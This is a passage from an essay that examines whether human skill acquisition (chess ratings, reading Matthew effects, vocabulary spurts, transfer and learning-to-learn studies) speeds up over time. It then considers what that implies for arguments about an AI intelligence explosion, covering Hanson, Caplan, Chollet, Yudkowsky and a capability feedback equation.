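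This agrees with the laboratory studies that fitted each person separately, and it suggests a different reading of the international ratings. Gaschler and colleagues took an average curve that Howard published in 2014, which rose from about 2200 to more than 2500, and calculated what share of the remaining gap the players closed at each step. The share stayed around 20 per cent with no sign of falling, which is what an exponential approach to a limit would predict.

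But many of the German players followed neither curve. Both formulas put the largest gains in the first year, whereas children who started young tended to gain more in each of their first few years than in the year before. They slowed down only later, which gives an S-curve. Among players born between 1970 and 1990, the average rating of every birth group rose in a straight line or accelerated during the first years.

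While a player's rating is accelerating, their odds against a fixed opponent grow faster than exponentially. Suppose a child gains 50 points in the first year, 100 in the second and 150 in the third. The child's odds are multiplied by 1.33, then 1.78, then 2.37, whereas exponential growth would multiply them by the same number each year. The second premise of the argument from human learning, that people's growing skill never makes their progress take off, needs a qualification, because some children's progress does take off for a few years before it levels out.

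The youngest starters' progress accelerated partly because they played few tournament games at first and more later, but their gain per game also increased during those years. Gaschler and colleagues had no record of how much the children studied or played at home. They suggest that children organise their practice better as they grow up, and can travel to more tournaments and read foreign chess books. If so, the acceleration comes at least partly from growing up, and an adult beginner might not show it. Ratings can also lag behind a child who improves quickly but plays few rated games, so some of the first year's progress may appear in the second.

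Gaschler's team estimated how common these deviations were by sorting the players into three equal groups based on their rating gains in the first three years. Only the top third gained more in the early years than in the later ones, and the bottom third even lost a few points at first. The researchers concluded that about two-thirds of players did not follow the predicted curve. That estimate is probably too high because ratings fluctuate. The bottom group will include many players who had bad luck in the early years, and their later gains will look large because their luck evened out. The averages for the children who started young don't have this problem, since nobody chose those children by their results.

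### Choosing a unit

Relabelling the vertical axis can turn any curve that always rises into a straight line. Gaschler and colleagues give the example of a player who starts at a rating of 1000 and closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap to 1500 each year. The ratings are 1000, 1100, 1180, 1244 and 1295, so the yearly gain shrinks from 100 points in the first year to 51 in the fourth. If 1000 is called level 0, 1100 level 1, 1180 level 2 and so on, the player goes up one level every year. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the player's skill doubles every year.

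If a typical learner has an Elo rating of R(t) after t years, the inverse function t(R) gives the time it takes to reach each rating. t(R) is also a good scale of skill, because it ranks players in the same order as Elo. On this scale, a typical learner's progress is a straight line by definition, and on the scale 2^(t(R)) it is exponential.

Researchers do rescale ratings, and for sensible reasons. In *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira wanted to identify the fast learners among about 820 online players. They argue that going from 2100 to 2200 takes more effort than going from 1200 to 1300, so comparing raw gains would have favoured the weaker players. They therefore adjusted each player's progress for the starting rating and for the growing difficulty of improvement. This makes the comparison between players fairer, but a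 scale adjusted for difficulty can't be used to find out whether learning slows down, because the adjustment removes the slowdown.

If a player takes two years to get from 1800 to 2000 and six to get from 2000 to 2200, those durations stay the same however the ratings are relabelled. But whether the two steps count as equal depends on the scale, so treating them as equal requires a reason to care about that scale's unit.

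For a chess player, the reason might be winning games against particular people. Against an opponent rated 2850, going from 2000 to 2100 adds about half a point to the expected score from 100 games, while going from 2750 to 2850 adds 14 points. A player who dreams of the world championship has good reason to think the second step is far larger, though Elo counts them as equal. Someone who plays only at a local club, against people rated about 1600, would instead think the step from 1600 to 1700 is far larger than the step from 2750 to 2850, because the first adds 14 points per 100 games there and the second adds practically nothing.

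An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a system can produce its successor, which neither an Elo rating nor the odds of winning a game measures. Either curve could flatten while a system's ability to do research grows, or rise steeply while that ability stays the same. The question of whether a scale measures this speedup also applies to scales for AI capability.

The choice of horizontal axis, years or games, also affects whether chess players seem to be developing faster or more slowly than they used to. Howard notes that the youngest grandmasters have been getting younger, while the median number of rated games it takes to earn the title has been rising. Part of that rise may come from FIDE's rules. From 1993 the federation gradually lowered the rating that players needed to get onto its list, so a young player's count now begins at a much earlier stage.

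### Are the best players still getting better?

The record rating gives a rough learning curve for top-level chess as a whole. Bobby Fischer reached 2785 in 1972, Garry Kasparov 2851 in 1999 and Carlsen 2882 in May 2014. The record rose by 66 points in the first 27 years, by 31 in the next 15 and not at all in the 12 years after that. Howard thinks the best humans may be near their limit.

Comparing ratings across half a century is risky, since a rating only measures a player against others at the time. FIDE's first list had 555 players, and the list of July 2026 had about 560,000. In the early 1970s only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700, and in July 2026 there were 35 players above that mark. Many people in chess suspect inflation. But Howard reports that researchers who compared players' moves with a computer's choices found that a 2700 player today is about as strong as one in 1971.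 So the top players have improved, perhaps because they train with computers.

If that is right, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 64 points in 100 games against Fischer at his. That is a modest gain over more than forty years, given that the number of players, the quality of coaching and the supply of recorded games all grew greatly. But the record rating depends on how far one player stands above the next few, so it could stay flat while the whole field improved together.

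### Do future champions speed up?

Averages might hide future champions whose improvement speeds up while most players' slows down, and perhaps only the champions' curves matter for a debate about exceptional minds. A review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seems at first to support this. They combined 19 data sets on 34,839 top performers in sport, chess, science, classical music and other professions. They conclude that outstanding children and outstanding adults are mostly different people, and that the world's best adults progressed more gradually in their early years than their closest rivals.

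One study compared 77 chess players who had ranked in the world's top ten under the age of 14 with 26 adults who had ranked in the senior top ten between 2015 and 2024. It reports that nearly 90 per cent of the two groups were different people. The figures were also close to 90 per cent for international athletes and for top pupils and university students in Britain.

The percentage needs some explanation. It refers to everyone who belongs to either group. If p is the share of young stars who become adult stars, and q is the share of adult stars who were young stars, the overlap is

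p / (1 + p·(1 − q)/q).

In athletics, 18 per cent of international juniors later reached the same level as seniors, and 28 per cent of international seniors had been international juniors. Under the formula, this is an overlap of about 12 per cent. The two groups can therefore be "nearly 90 per cent different" even when more than a quarter of adult stars were also stars as teenagers. In chess, there were also far fewer places at the top for adults than for children, because the senior top ten changes slowly while children grow out of their age group. Most of the 77 children would not have reached the senior top ten even if early rank had predicted adult rank perfectly.

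Early success is still a very good sign. Güllich and colleagues estimate that the odds of reaching an international senior championship are about 49 times higher for athletes who competed in an international junior one than for others. Most adult stars nonetheless never competed in an international junior championship, because more than 99 per cent of young athletes don't.

The claim about gradual progress in chess is based on only 24 players. Fifteen had ranked in the world's top three, and nine had ranked between fourth and tenth. On average, the top-three group was 48 rating points stronger than the other group at their peak but had been 62 points weaker at 14, and fewer of them had become grandmasters by that age.

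One of the groups has only nine people, so a single prodigy can make a large difference. If one of the nine had been 200 points weaker at 14, the gap would have shrunk from 62 points to 40. The players also grew up at different times. The review's example of a less remarkable youth in chess is Viswanathan Anand, but a reader commenting on the newsletter The Common Reader objected that he was playing for India's senior team at 15 and won the national championship at 16. Anand turned 14 in 1983, when children had no useful chess computers to train with and fewer chances to earn an international rating. If more of the top three came from earlier generations, their ratings at 14 would be lower for that reason alone.

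### Selection among the elite

Critics objected more generally that the pattern might come from studying only people who had succeeded. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review had made this mistake, and pointed out that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short man gets into the league only if he is exceptionally good at everything else, so short players there may look as good as tall ones, or better.

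Michel Nivard made the argument in detail in a 2025 preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. A collider is something that two other things influence, as height and skill both influence whether a man gets into the NBA. Looking only at men who got in can create an association between height and skill or reverse an existing one. Nivard writes that early and adult performance are positively associated in the population but that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association", as quoted in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne.

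In an invented example of when this happens, 100 of 1,000 young players are already strong at 14. As adults, 65 of the 1,000 are outstanding and 220 are good.

| | Strong at 14 | Weaker at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 100 | 900 |
| Outstanding as adults | 20 | 45 |
| Good as adults | 40 | 180 |
| Share outstanding among all players | 20% | 5% |
| Share outstanding among all good and outstanding adults | 33% | 20% |
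| Share outstanding if good adults enter the sample only when they were strong at 14 | 33% | 100% |

Players who are strong at 14 are four times as likely as other players to become outstanding. But suppose that adults who are good but not outstanding get into the records only if an early reputation brought them a sponsor and invitations to the right tournaments. The sample then contains 60 people who were strong at 14, a third of whom are outstanding, and 45 who were weaker, all of whom are outstanding. A researcher with only this sample would conclude that early strength is a disadvantage.

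The row above it shows a sample of every good and outstanding adult, whatever they were like at 14. Choosing people purely by their adult level shrinks the early stars' advantage in this example but doesn't reverse it. For it to reverse, early performance must also affect who gets into the sample independently of adult level.

That makes the objection stronger for some of the review's evidence than for the rest. Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 scientists who had been nominated but never won, and found that the laureates had ranked lower in citations early on. People may nominate a scientist for a famous early paper, so early success could well have helped some of the nominees get into that sample. The chess players were selected by their adult rank. Invitations to elite tournaments may have helped some early stars reach the top ten,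 but this would be a weak form of the bias. For chess, the small number of players and the difference in generations are bigger worries.

In their *Science* review, Güllich and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the best adults differ so little that no predictor could show up clearly, and the second is that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. They reply that neither effect would turn a positive link into a negative one, or make the same kind of practice help juniors and hinder seniors. This is a fair answer, at least in simple cases like the one in the table, but it doesn't address selection on both early and adult performance, which can produce such reversals.

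The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tested the problem with simulations and long-term records from chess and athletics. It found that selection alone could weaken or reverse the relationship between success and the factors that predict it, and that the results depended strongly on who stayed in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. It adds that people can reach outstanding performance in more than one way. A large group whose members follow many different paths may produce most of the champions, even if each member is much less likely than a prodigy to become one.

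Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, accepts that young stars and adult stars overlap less than people tend to think, but warns that a negative correlation within an elite group doesn't show that early success does harm. The German chess records support this warning. Gaschler and colleagues didn't select players by how good they became, and the players who made no progress in the first three years had only partly caught up after ten.

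The review would be weak evidence of acceleration even if its chess figures were exactly right. The top three gained 110 more points than their closest rivals between the age of 14 and their peak, or roughly seven extra points a year if they peaked at about 30. Their curves flattened a little later or a little less, which can happen even if a player improves more slowly every year. Carlsen took up chess seriously at eight and joined FIDE's list at ten. His rating rose almost vertically for his first 199 rated games, but his progress then slowed and stopped at around 1,000 games.

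## Does getting better make people learn faster?

Skill grows exponentially only if each gain speeds up further gains, and we can't tell from a slow learning curve whether that happens. Suppose one pianist always learns at the same speed, and each new level of difficulty takes the same amount of work. Another learns twice as fast after five years, but by then each new level takes twice as much work. Both improve at a constant pace, but only the second has a feedback loop. The argument from human learning works only if people are like the second pianist.

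The direct way to tell the two apart is to give beginners and experts the same unfamiliar material and measure how quickly they learn it. Researchers have rarely done this with people who have decades of experience. More often they have asked whether pupils who know more also learn more, and whether practising one task improves performance on another, which psychologists call transfer.

### Compound interest

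In *You and Your Research* (1986), the mathematician Richard Hamming compared knowledge and productivity to compound interest. As a young man at Bell Labs, Hamming learned that the brilliant John Tukey was slightly younger than he was, and complained to a colleague named Bode. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for that many years.

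Hamming claimed that if two people have about the same ability and one works ten per cent more, that person will produce more than twice as much. If productivity grows exponentially with work, the harder worker would need to go through eleven doublings in a forty-year career while the other went through ten. The other person's productivity would then have to double every four years, rising about a thousandfold in all. Nobody publishes a thousand times as many papers at 65 as at 25. Later papers may be more important, but hardly by enough to make up the difference.

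Hamming's compounding also includes opportunities, which don't have to involve faster learning. A well-known scientist may attract better students and collaborators while learning at the same speed as before. *Compounded Self Improvement* (2018), by a computer scientist, is more directly about learning. It argues that people who know more have more context for new concepts, so they can connect and understand more of them, and their research ability grows faster than the time they put in. The writer had watched many students go through this, but presents the claim as opinion.

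### Do people who know more learn more?

Psychologists have tested a version of this idea in hundreds of studies. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 8,776 results and found that what people knew before a course or lesson predicted what they knew afterwards well, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation would be high even if nobody had learned anything, because the people who were ahead at the start would still be ahead at the end. So it doesn't prove that knowledge helps people learn, although many researchers had treated correlations like this as proof.

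A better test is whether people who know more gain more. Simonsmeier and colleagues mainly used the normalised gain,

(final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score),

which is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes. Someone who goes from 0 to 50 per cent and someone who goes from 80 to 90 both have a normalised gain of one half. If everyone closed the same share of the gap whatever they already knew, as in an exponential approach to a limit, prior knowledge would have no correlation with this gain. A strong feedback loop would make the correlation positive. Across 697 results from 69 studies, the average was −0.06, which could easily be zero. In plain points, people who knew more gained less (−0.26), partly because they had less room to improve.

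Results vary widely around the average. Simonsmeier and colleagues calculated that 95 per cent of studies should find a correlation between −0.69 and 0.62. One reason may be that the same knowledge can both help and hinder learning. It lets people group new information into chunks and judge whether a claim is plausible, but it can also make them miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind. Children who know whole numbers well often find fractions confusing for that reason.

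Knowledgeable learners did better when the teaching was demanding. They also closed a larger share of the gap when lessons included written material (a correlation of 0.22). Experts mostly learn from difficult texts and unsolved problems, so an average over ordinary lessons may understate how much their knowledge helps them. Random error in the first test also lowers the correlation, because lucky guesses raise some learners' first scores and are unlikely to be repeated on the later test.

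Most of these studies compared people who differed in many ways besides knowledge. An experiment can avoid this by giving only some people the knowledge. In a 2025 experiment by Buchin and Mulligan, described in *The prior knowledge paradox*, people who had trained in a subject learned no more new material about it than others did. But the training lasted only three days, and the education writer Carl Hendrick objects that this is closer to recent exposure than to expertise, which takes months or years to develop. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that knowledge speeds up learning immediately, but not against the idea that it does so once people have a large store of connected knowledge.

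### Readers who pull ahead

Researchers have worked out the feedback loop between skill and learning in most detail for reading. In *Matthew effects in reading*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich (1986) argued that children who read well read more, which teaches them more words and makes them better readers still. Poor readers struggle through texts that are too hard for them, avoid reading and fall further behind. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

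Stanovich cites counts by the researcher Andrew Biemiller of how many words first-year pupils read per session in class.

| Month | Most able groups | Average groups | Least able groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 12.2 | 11.9 | not yet reading |
| January | 51.9 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| April | 81.4 | 72.3 | 31.6 |

Between January and April, the most able groups' lead over the least able grew from about 40 words read to 50, but the ratio between them fell from four and a half to just over two and a half. By April, the average groups had nearly caught up with the most able. Differences in reading volume probably grow later. Stanovich also cites an estimate, offered as a guess, that the least motivated pupils in the middle grades read 100,000 words a year at school, average pupils a million, and the keenest ten million or more.

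Much of this loop comes from better readers practicing more. A child who reads ten times as much will learn more words in a year, but won't necessarily learn more from each page. Stanovich argues that good readers also learn more per page, because they are better at working out unfamiliar words even when researchers control for what they already know. But that advantage may not come from reading, since some children may simply be better at both reading and working out new words.

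These loops can also end. Noticing that "cat" consists of three sounds helps a child learn to read, and learning to read makes the child better at noticing such sounds. According to Stanovich, this loop probably stops mattering once children recognise most words on sight, but he expected the loop between vocabulary and reading to continue into adulthood.

*Individual Differences in Reading Development* (Pfost, Hattie and Dörfler, 2014) reviewed 25 years of research and found no general tendency for the gap between good and poor readers to widen over time, as Stanovich's account predicts, or to narrow. The average correlation between children's starting level and their later growth was −0.21, so weaker readers tended to catch up a little. But *A Review of Individual Differences in Reading Development* (Scammacca, 2014) notes that narrowing gaps were more common in studies whose tests were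 imprecise, too easy or too hard. More precise tests tended to show stable or widening gaps.

A later study followed about 155,000 Australian pupils from Year 3 to Year 9. *Our research shows Australian students who are behind in primary school can catch up by high school*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that pupils who started below average made more progress in both reading and numeracy. The researchers suggest that teachers may concentrate on struggling pupils. If so, the catching up would partly reflect how teachers divide their attention.

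The choice of scale is a problem in reading, as it is in chess. Protopapas, Parrila and Simos (2016), in *In search of Matthew effects in reading*, argue that nobody can test whether the gap between good and poor readers widens, because reading tests rank children without measuring how far apart they are. Reading speed can be measured in words a minute, but the answer still depends on whether we compare absolute or percentage differences. *A Comparison of Eye Movement Measures across Reading Efficiency Quartile Groups* gives average speeds for American students. In Grade 2, the slowest quarter read 72 words a minute and the fastest quarter 169. In Grade 12, the figures were 128 and 275. The gap in words a minute was 50 per cent larger in Grade 12, but the slow readers' speed was 78 per cent higher than in Grade 2, while the fast readers' was only 63 per cent higher.

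Whether the gap between children widens or narrows doesn't show whether getting better makes them learn faster. The gap widens without any such feedback if children learn at different constant speeds, and a ceiling on performance can narrow it even if the feedback is strong.

### The vocabulary spurt

Many children say only a few words for months and then, during their second year, start picking up new ones much faster. This looks like a feedback loop, and psychologists have proposed several ways that known words might help children learn others. For example, if there is a cup and another object on the table, a child who knows the word "cup" may guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object.

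In *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion*, McMurray (2007) used a simulation to show that the vocabulary spurt can happen even if a child's ability to learn never changes. The simulated child learns 10,000 words at once. Every word gains one point at each time step, and the child knows the word when its points reach a threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve, with a few low, most in the middle and a few high.

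The table below works through an invented version, in which the average threshold is 4,000 points and the standard deviation is 1,000.

| Time steps | Words learned in this period | Words known at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 214 | 227 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 1,359 | 1,586 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 3,413 | 5,000 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 3,413 | 8,413 |
| 5,000–6,000 | 1,359 | 9,772 |

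For the first 4,000 steps the child seems to learn faster and faster, although every word is progressing at the same steady rate. This happens because there are few easy words and many moderately hard ones, which are all learned at around the same time. In one of McMurray's own runs, the child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600.

McMurray also ran versions in which each known word made the others easier or harder to learn. Vocabulary growth accelerated in both, so a spurt can happen even when knowing more words makes new ones harder to learn. Growth also accelerated when McMurray estimated the difficulty of 2,000 real English words from how often people use them.

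Real children may still well use known words to learn new ones faster, but a spurt is not evidence that they do. McMurray expects the same pattern wherever someone learns many things in parallel, which could also explain why the young German chess players' ratings rose faster each year at first. They may have been learning hundreds of tactics and endgames at once, few of them easy, without getting any better at learning chess.

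### From one field to another

A feedback loop confined to one subject could fade as the learner masters it. A general loop, in which getting better at anything makes a person better at learning everything, would be much more powerful. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued against the idea that improvement generalises this way. As *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarises their theory, practice in one field helps in another only to the extent that the two share elements. Geometry should therefore help with calculus (near transfer), but chess should do little for reading (far transfer).

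Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). This may be partly because clever children are more likely to take up chess and stick with it, though some educators have concluded that chess makes children cleverer. *Your move* sets out the case that chess helps with mathematics, which is that a chessboard is a coordinate grid and analysing a position resembles solving a problem.

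Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory. Chess seemed to help most, with an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations on other cognitive and school tests. But most of these experiments compared the chess players with children who did nothing new. A new activity can raise scores for a while because it is exciting or because people expect it to work, so better experiments give the comparison group another new activity.

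| Training | Tested on | Benefit compared with children given no activity | Benefit compared with children given another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Other cognitive and school tests | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Other cognitive and school tests | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A benefit of 0.44 standard deviations would put the average trained child ahead of about 67 per cent of untrained children, while a benefit of 0.03 would put them ahead of about 51 per cent. Only one chess experiment had an active comparison group, and the benefit there was 0.10.

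Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later pooled 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people of all ages and added video games and exercise games. After they corrected for weak comparison groups and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effect fell from 0.12 to 0.00, with hardly any variation between types of training. These programmes are short compared with the time it takes to become an expert, but the results give little reason to think that far transfer would appear after ten years.

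### Seventy-nine digits

One student's memory training shows that a very large gain can stay within a narrow field. Most people can repeat about seven random digits in order after hearing them. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who went from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of laboratory practice. The student was Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson remembers in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a typical Carnegie Mellon undergraduate.

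Faloon was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times. For instance, 3492 can become 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. This replaced four meaningless items with one he could connect to something he already knew. Chase and Ericsson argue that skilled people perform such feats by storing new information in long-term memory, with cues for retrieving it quickly, which gets around the limits of short-term memory.

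Faloon's prior knowledge clearly sped up his learning. His method also worked on other tests of memory for digits, where he matched people who had trained all their lives. But it works only on material that can stand for a running time. He had learned a new code for digits rather than improved his memory in general, so his 230 hours of practice gave him no obvious advantage in remembering a string of letters.

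Experts in other fields also get around the limits of working memory. Chase and Ericsson note that people skilled at mental arithmetic can usually remember two or three times as many digits as others, and that expert telegraph operators could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming message. If limited working memory holds learners back, as Kellogg believes it does young writers, this kind of skill should speed up learning within the same field, but it would not help a telegraph operator learn the piano.

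### Learning to learn

Transfer experiments mostly measure how well people do on a second task, so they can miss an improvement in how quickly people learn it. Harry Harlow studied learning speed in 1949 by giving monkeys hundreds of puzzles. Each puzzle had two new objects, and food was always under the same one. At first the monkeys needed many attempts to learn which object to pick. After a few hundred puzzles, they were right almost every time from the second attempt on. They had learned to stay with an object that had food under it and to switch if it had none.

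This is a real gain in learning speed, and Harlow called the result a learning set. The gain stopped once the monkeys could learn a new puzzle in one attempt, because the first choice has to be a guess. The rule also works only for puzzles of this kind.

Playing action video games may help people learn other tasks faster. In *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"*, Zhang, Chopin and colleagues (2021) had people play either action games or other video games for 45 hours, then taught both groups two new tasks. The visual task was to judge the tilt of a faint pattern. The memory task was to follow a stream of letters and a stream of squares and notice when an item matched one from several steps earlier. In an experiment with 25 people, the action players learned both tasks faster. In a second experiment, with 52 people, the average action player learned the visual task faster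 than roughly 80 per cent of the other group and the memory task faster than about 87 per cent.

In *Learning and Transfer* (2024), Bavelier and Green, who both worked on these experiments, think that action games improve people's control of their attention, so they take in more from each attempt at a new task. This is compatible with some of the disappointing transfer results. In the second experiment, the two groups were equally good when they began the new tasks, so a researcher who had tested them only once, right after the gaming, would have found no difference between them.

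The evidence is still thin. About a quarter of the people who enrolled in each experiment didn't finish. In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues dropped the analysis they had registered in advance because it assumed a link between two tasks that the data didn't show. The action players also expected their games to help them more, though the researchers concluded that this didn't explain the result. Independent teams would need to find effects of this size before anyone could be confident in them.

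Even if the effect is real, it is a single increase in learning speed. On the visual task, the action players reached about the same final level as the others, but sooner. Exponential growth would require their faster learning to speed up their learning again, and neither experiment tested whether it did.

### How strong is the loop?

People who know more about a field learn some things in it far faster. A pianist may need only a week for a sonata that was once out of reach. But professional musicians spend most of their effort on music that is still hard for them, where the speed advantage largely disappears because the material has become harder as their ability to learn has improved. If these two changes roughly cancel out, that would explain why students in the tutoring data who started ahead on a skill gained hardly more per attempt, and why the correlation between prior knowledge and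 normalised gains was near zero. Both findings come from courses lasting months at most, so the balance could be different over a career.

Practice can add to the loop, as it does for keen readers, but like the violinists, learners eventually reach a daily limit.

In almost every good experiment, getting better in one field barely speeds up learning in another, and the exceptions are small studies of attention. But these experiments don't measure the effect of learning to read, because nearly everyone in them could already read or was learning to. Reading speeds up the study of history, chemistry and most other subjects. This is consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, because written text is an element that almost all fields share. Arithmetic probably has a similar effect on a narrower range of subjects. But people usually acquire these skills in childhood, and researchers have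 not found anything learned in adulthood that speeds up learning as broadly.

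## Does human learning count against an intelligence explosion?

People can become very skilled without getting much better at learning, and some sceptics of an intelligence explosion see this as a reason to expect the same of machines. But the best-known sceptics make quite different arguments, only some of which depend on how people learn.

### Many separate skills

Robin Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds they are so good at everything that they can take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because there is no reason to expect one theory to improve people's health, jokes and investments.

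Hanson thinks "intelligence" is almost as broad a term. We call a person, a machine or a company intelligent when it has many useful abilities. To make it smarter, someone has to improve many of them, which can rarely be done quickly. Hanson allows for one exception, when a single obstacle is holding back all of someone's abilities. For example, a person on a drug that leaves them barely able to think will improve at almost everything when it wears off.

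The experiments on transfer support Hanson in the case of people, since training in chess, music or memory hardly helps with anything else. Hanson applies the point to learning too, writing in a passage Tomasik quotes that to become much better at learning, a project would have to improve at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". But the transfer experiments trained people on particular tasks without changing the design of their brains, so they can't show how much a better design would improve.

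The economist Bryan Caplan is more sceptical than Hanson, who expects superintelligent machines to arrive, but gradually. In Econlib's *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, Caplan observes that adults with high IQs typically don't get smarter over time, even if they study intelligence for a living. He adds that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

A stable IQ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score compares people with others of the same age and would stay flat if everyone improved together. A reader commenting on the post at Econlib (2013) also objected that people do make themselves more capable, with pencil and paper, computers and organisations. A psychologist who discovered exactly how a genius's brain differed from an ordinary one would still have no way to rewire their own, which is why intelligence researchers don't become more intelligent.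 Caplan's example shows that people can't act on such knowledge, but not how much they would gain if they could.

Hanson largely agrees that self-reinforcing processes slow down. *Value Explosions Are Rare* gives the example of a company that hopes a new feature will attract customers, whose money will pay for the next feature, and so on. This happens, but rarely and not for long. Hanson names the world economy as an important exception, because small improvements all over the world have made further improvements easier for a very long time. Hanson admits having no good model of why.

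### Civilisation as a learner

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, draws instead on the history of whole societies. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

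Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system. A clever child raised alone in the jungle would achieve very little, because most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions. That larger system has been improving itself for thousands of years. Robots help to build better robots, and larger empires have the means to conquer more territory. But other parts of the system become bottlenecks, so progress stays roughly linear. Chollet's example is physics, which he thinks advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. An earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that progress has been linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

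Progress in physics, like skill at the piano, has no natural unit. Someone who values relativity and quantum mechanics most would say that physics has slowed down, while someone who counts useful applications might say it has sped up. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky offers a measurement of scientific progress. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bureaucracy, which wouldn't necessarily hold back a single machine.

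Yudkowsky's better reply to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress linearly is that the world economy improves itself and has grown exponentially. Chollet's own example of personal investing also counts against it, since money that earns a fixed return compounds. But exponential growth can be slow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a savings account with 1 per cent interest. The economy is therefore a good counterexample to Chollet's claim, but not to the claim that self-improving systems progress gradually.

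### The feedback equation

A single equation covers all these possibilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as the common way to model AI that improves AI:

dI/dt = k·I^p,

where I is the system's capability, k sets the overall speed and p is the returns to capability. When I doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If p is 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one, and if p is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast. These are Tomasik's two equations, one for people building AI and the other for AI building itself.

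The invented systems below all start with a capability of 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| p | Shape | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slowing down | 15 | 495 | 5 million |
| 0 | Straight line | 10 | 90 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | Faster than a straight line | 8.3 | 43 | 612 |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | 23 | 69 |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 20 years | 5.9 | 13.7 | 19.4 |
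| 2 | Infinite after 10 years | 5 | 9 | 9.99 |

If p is between 0 and 2, the first doubling takes five to ten years. Someone with only noisy data from that doubling could easily mistake one curve for another, even though one system would take thousands of years to grow a thousandfold and another would take ten.

Tomasik doubts that anything special happens when AI takes over its own improvement. People now improve machines less intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than improving something as intelligent as they are. Similarly, a company can copy the market leader's designs only until it catches up. If Tomasik is right, k could fall just as p rises, and progress might slow at first.

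Felten suggests that the feedback could be much weaker than Tomasik's second equation implies. The ratings of chess computers rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence. Suppose a machine that scores 10 on some scale gains one point a year. A machine that scores 1,000 would then gain three points a year, so it would grow by 0.3 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent.

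*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes a problem with this analogy. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs' odds against a fixed opponent rose exponentially. If the ability to design machines grows like those odds rather than like the ratings, the rate of improvement scales as a power of intelligence, and the feedback could be strong. We can't determine from chess records which comparison is right.

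The value of p also depends on the scale. If a system's capability grows exponentially, p is 1, but the logarithm of its capability grows linearly, so on that scale p is 0. However, switching between a scale and its logarithm doesn't change whether the equation predicts infinite capability in finite time, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

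In practice, capability won't become infinite, partly because improvement comes in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" for the time one round of the improvement loop takes. If this can't fall below some minimum, such as a week, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be far faster than exponential. If a system's capability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, with the rate continuing to rise by 10 percentage points a month, it would eventually outpace every exponential without becoming infinite.

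### What students can show

Tomasik asks why the rate of improvement should be proportional to intelligence and answers by quoting Hanson. Hanson notes that students learn how to learn, but schooling still becomes less valuable as they go on because schools teach the most valuable ideas first. Factory workers improve more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the engineers' design problems got harder.

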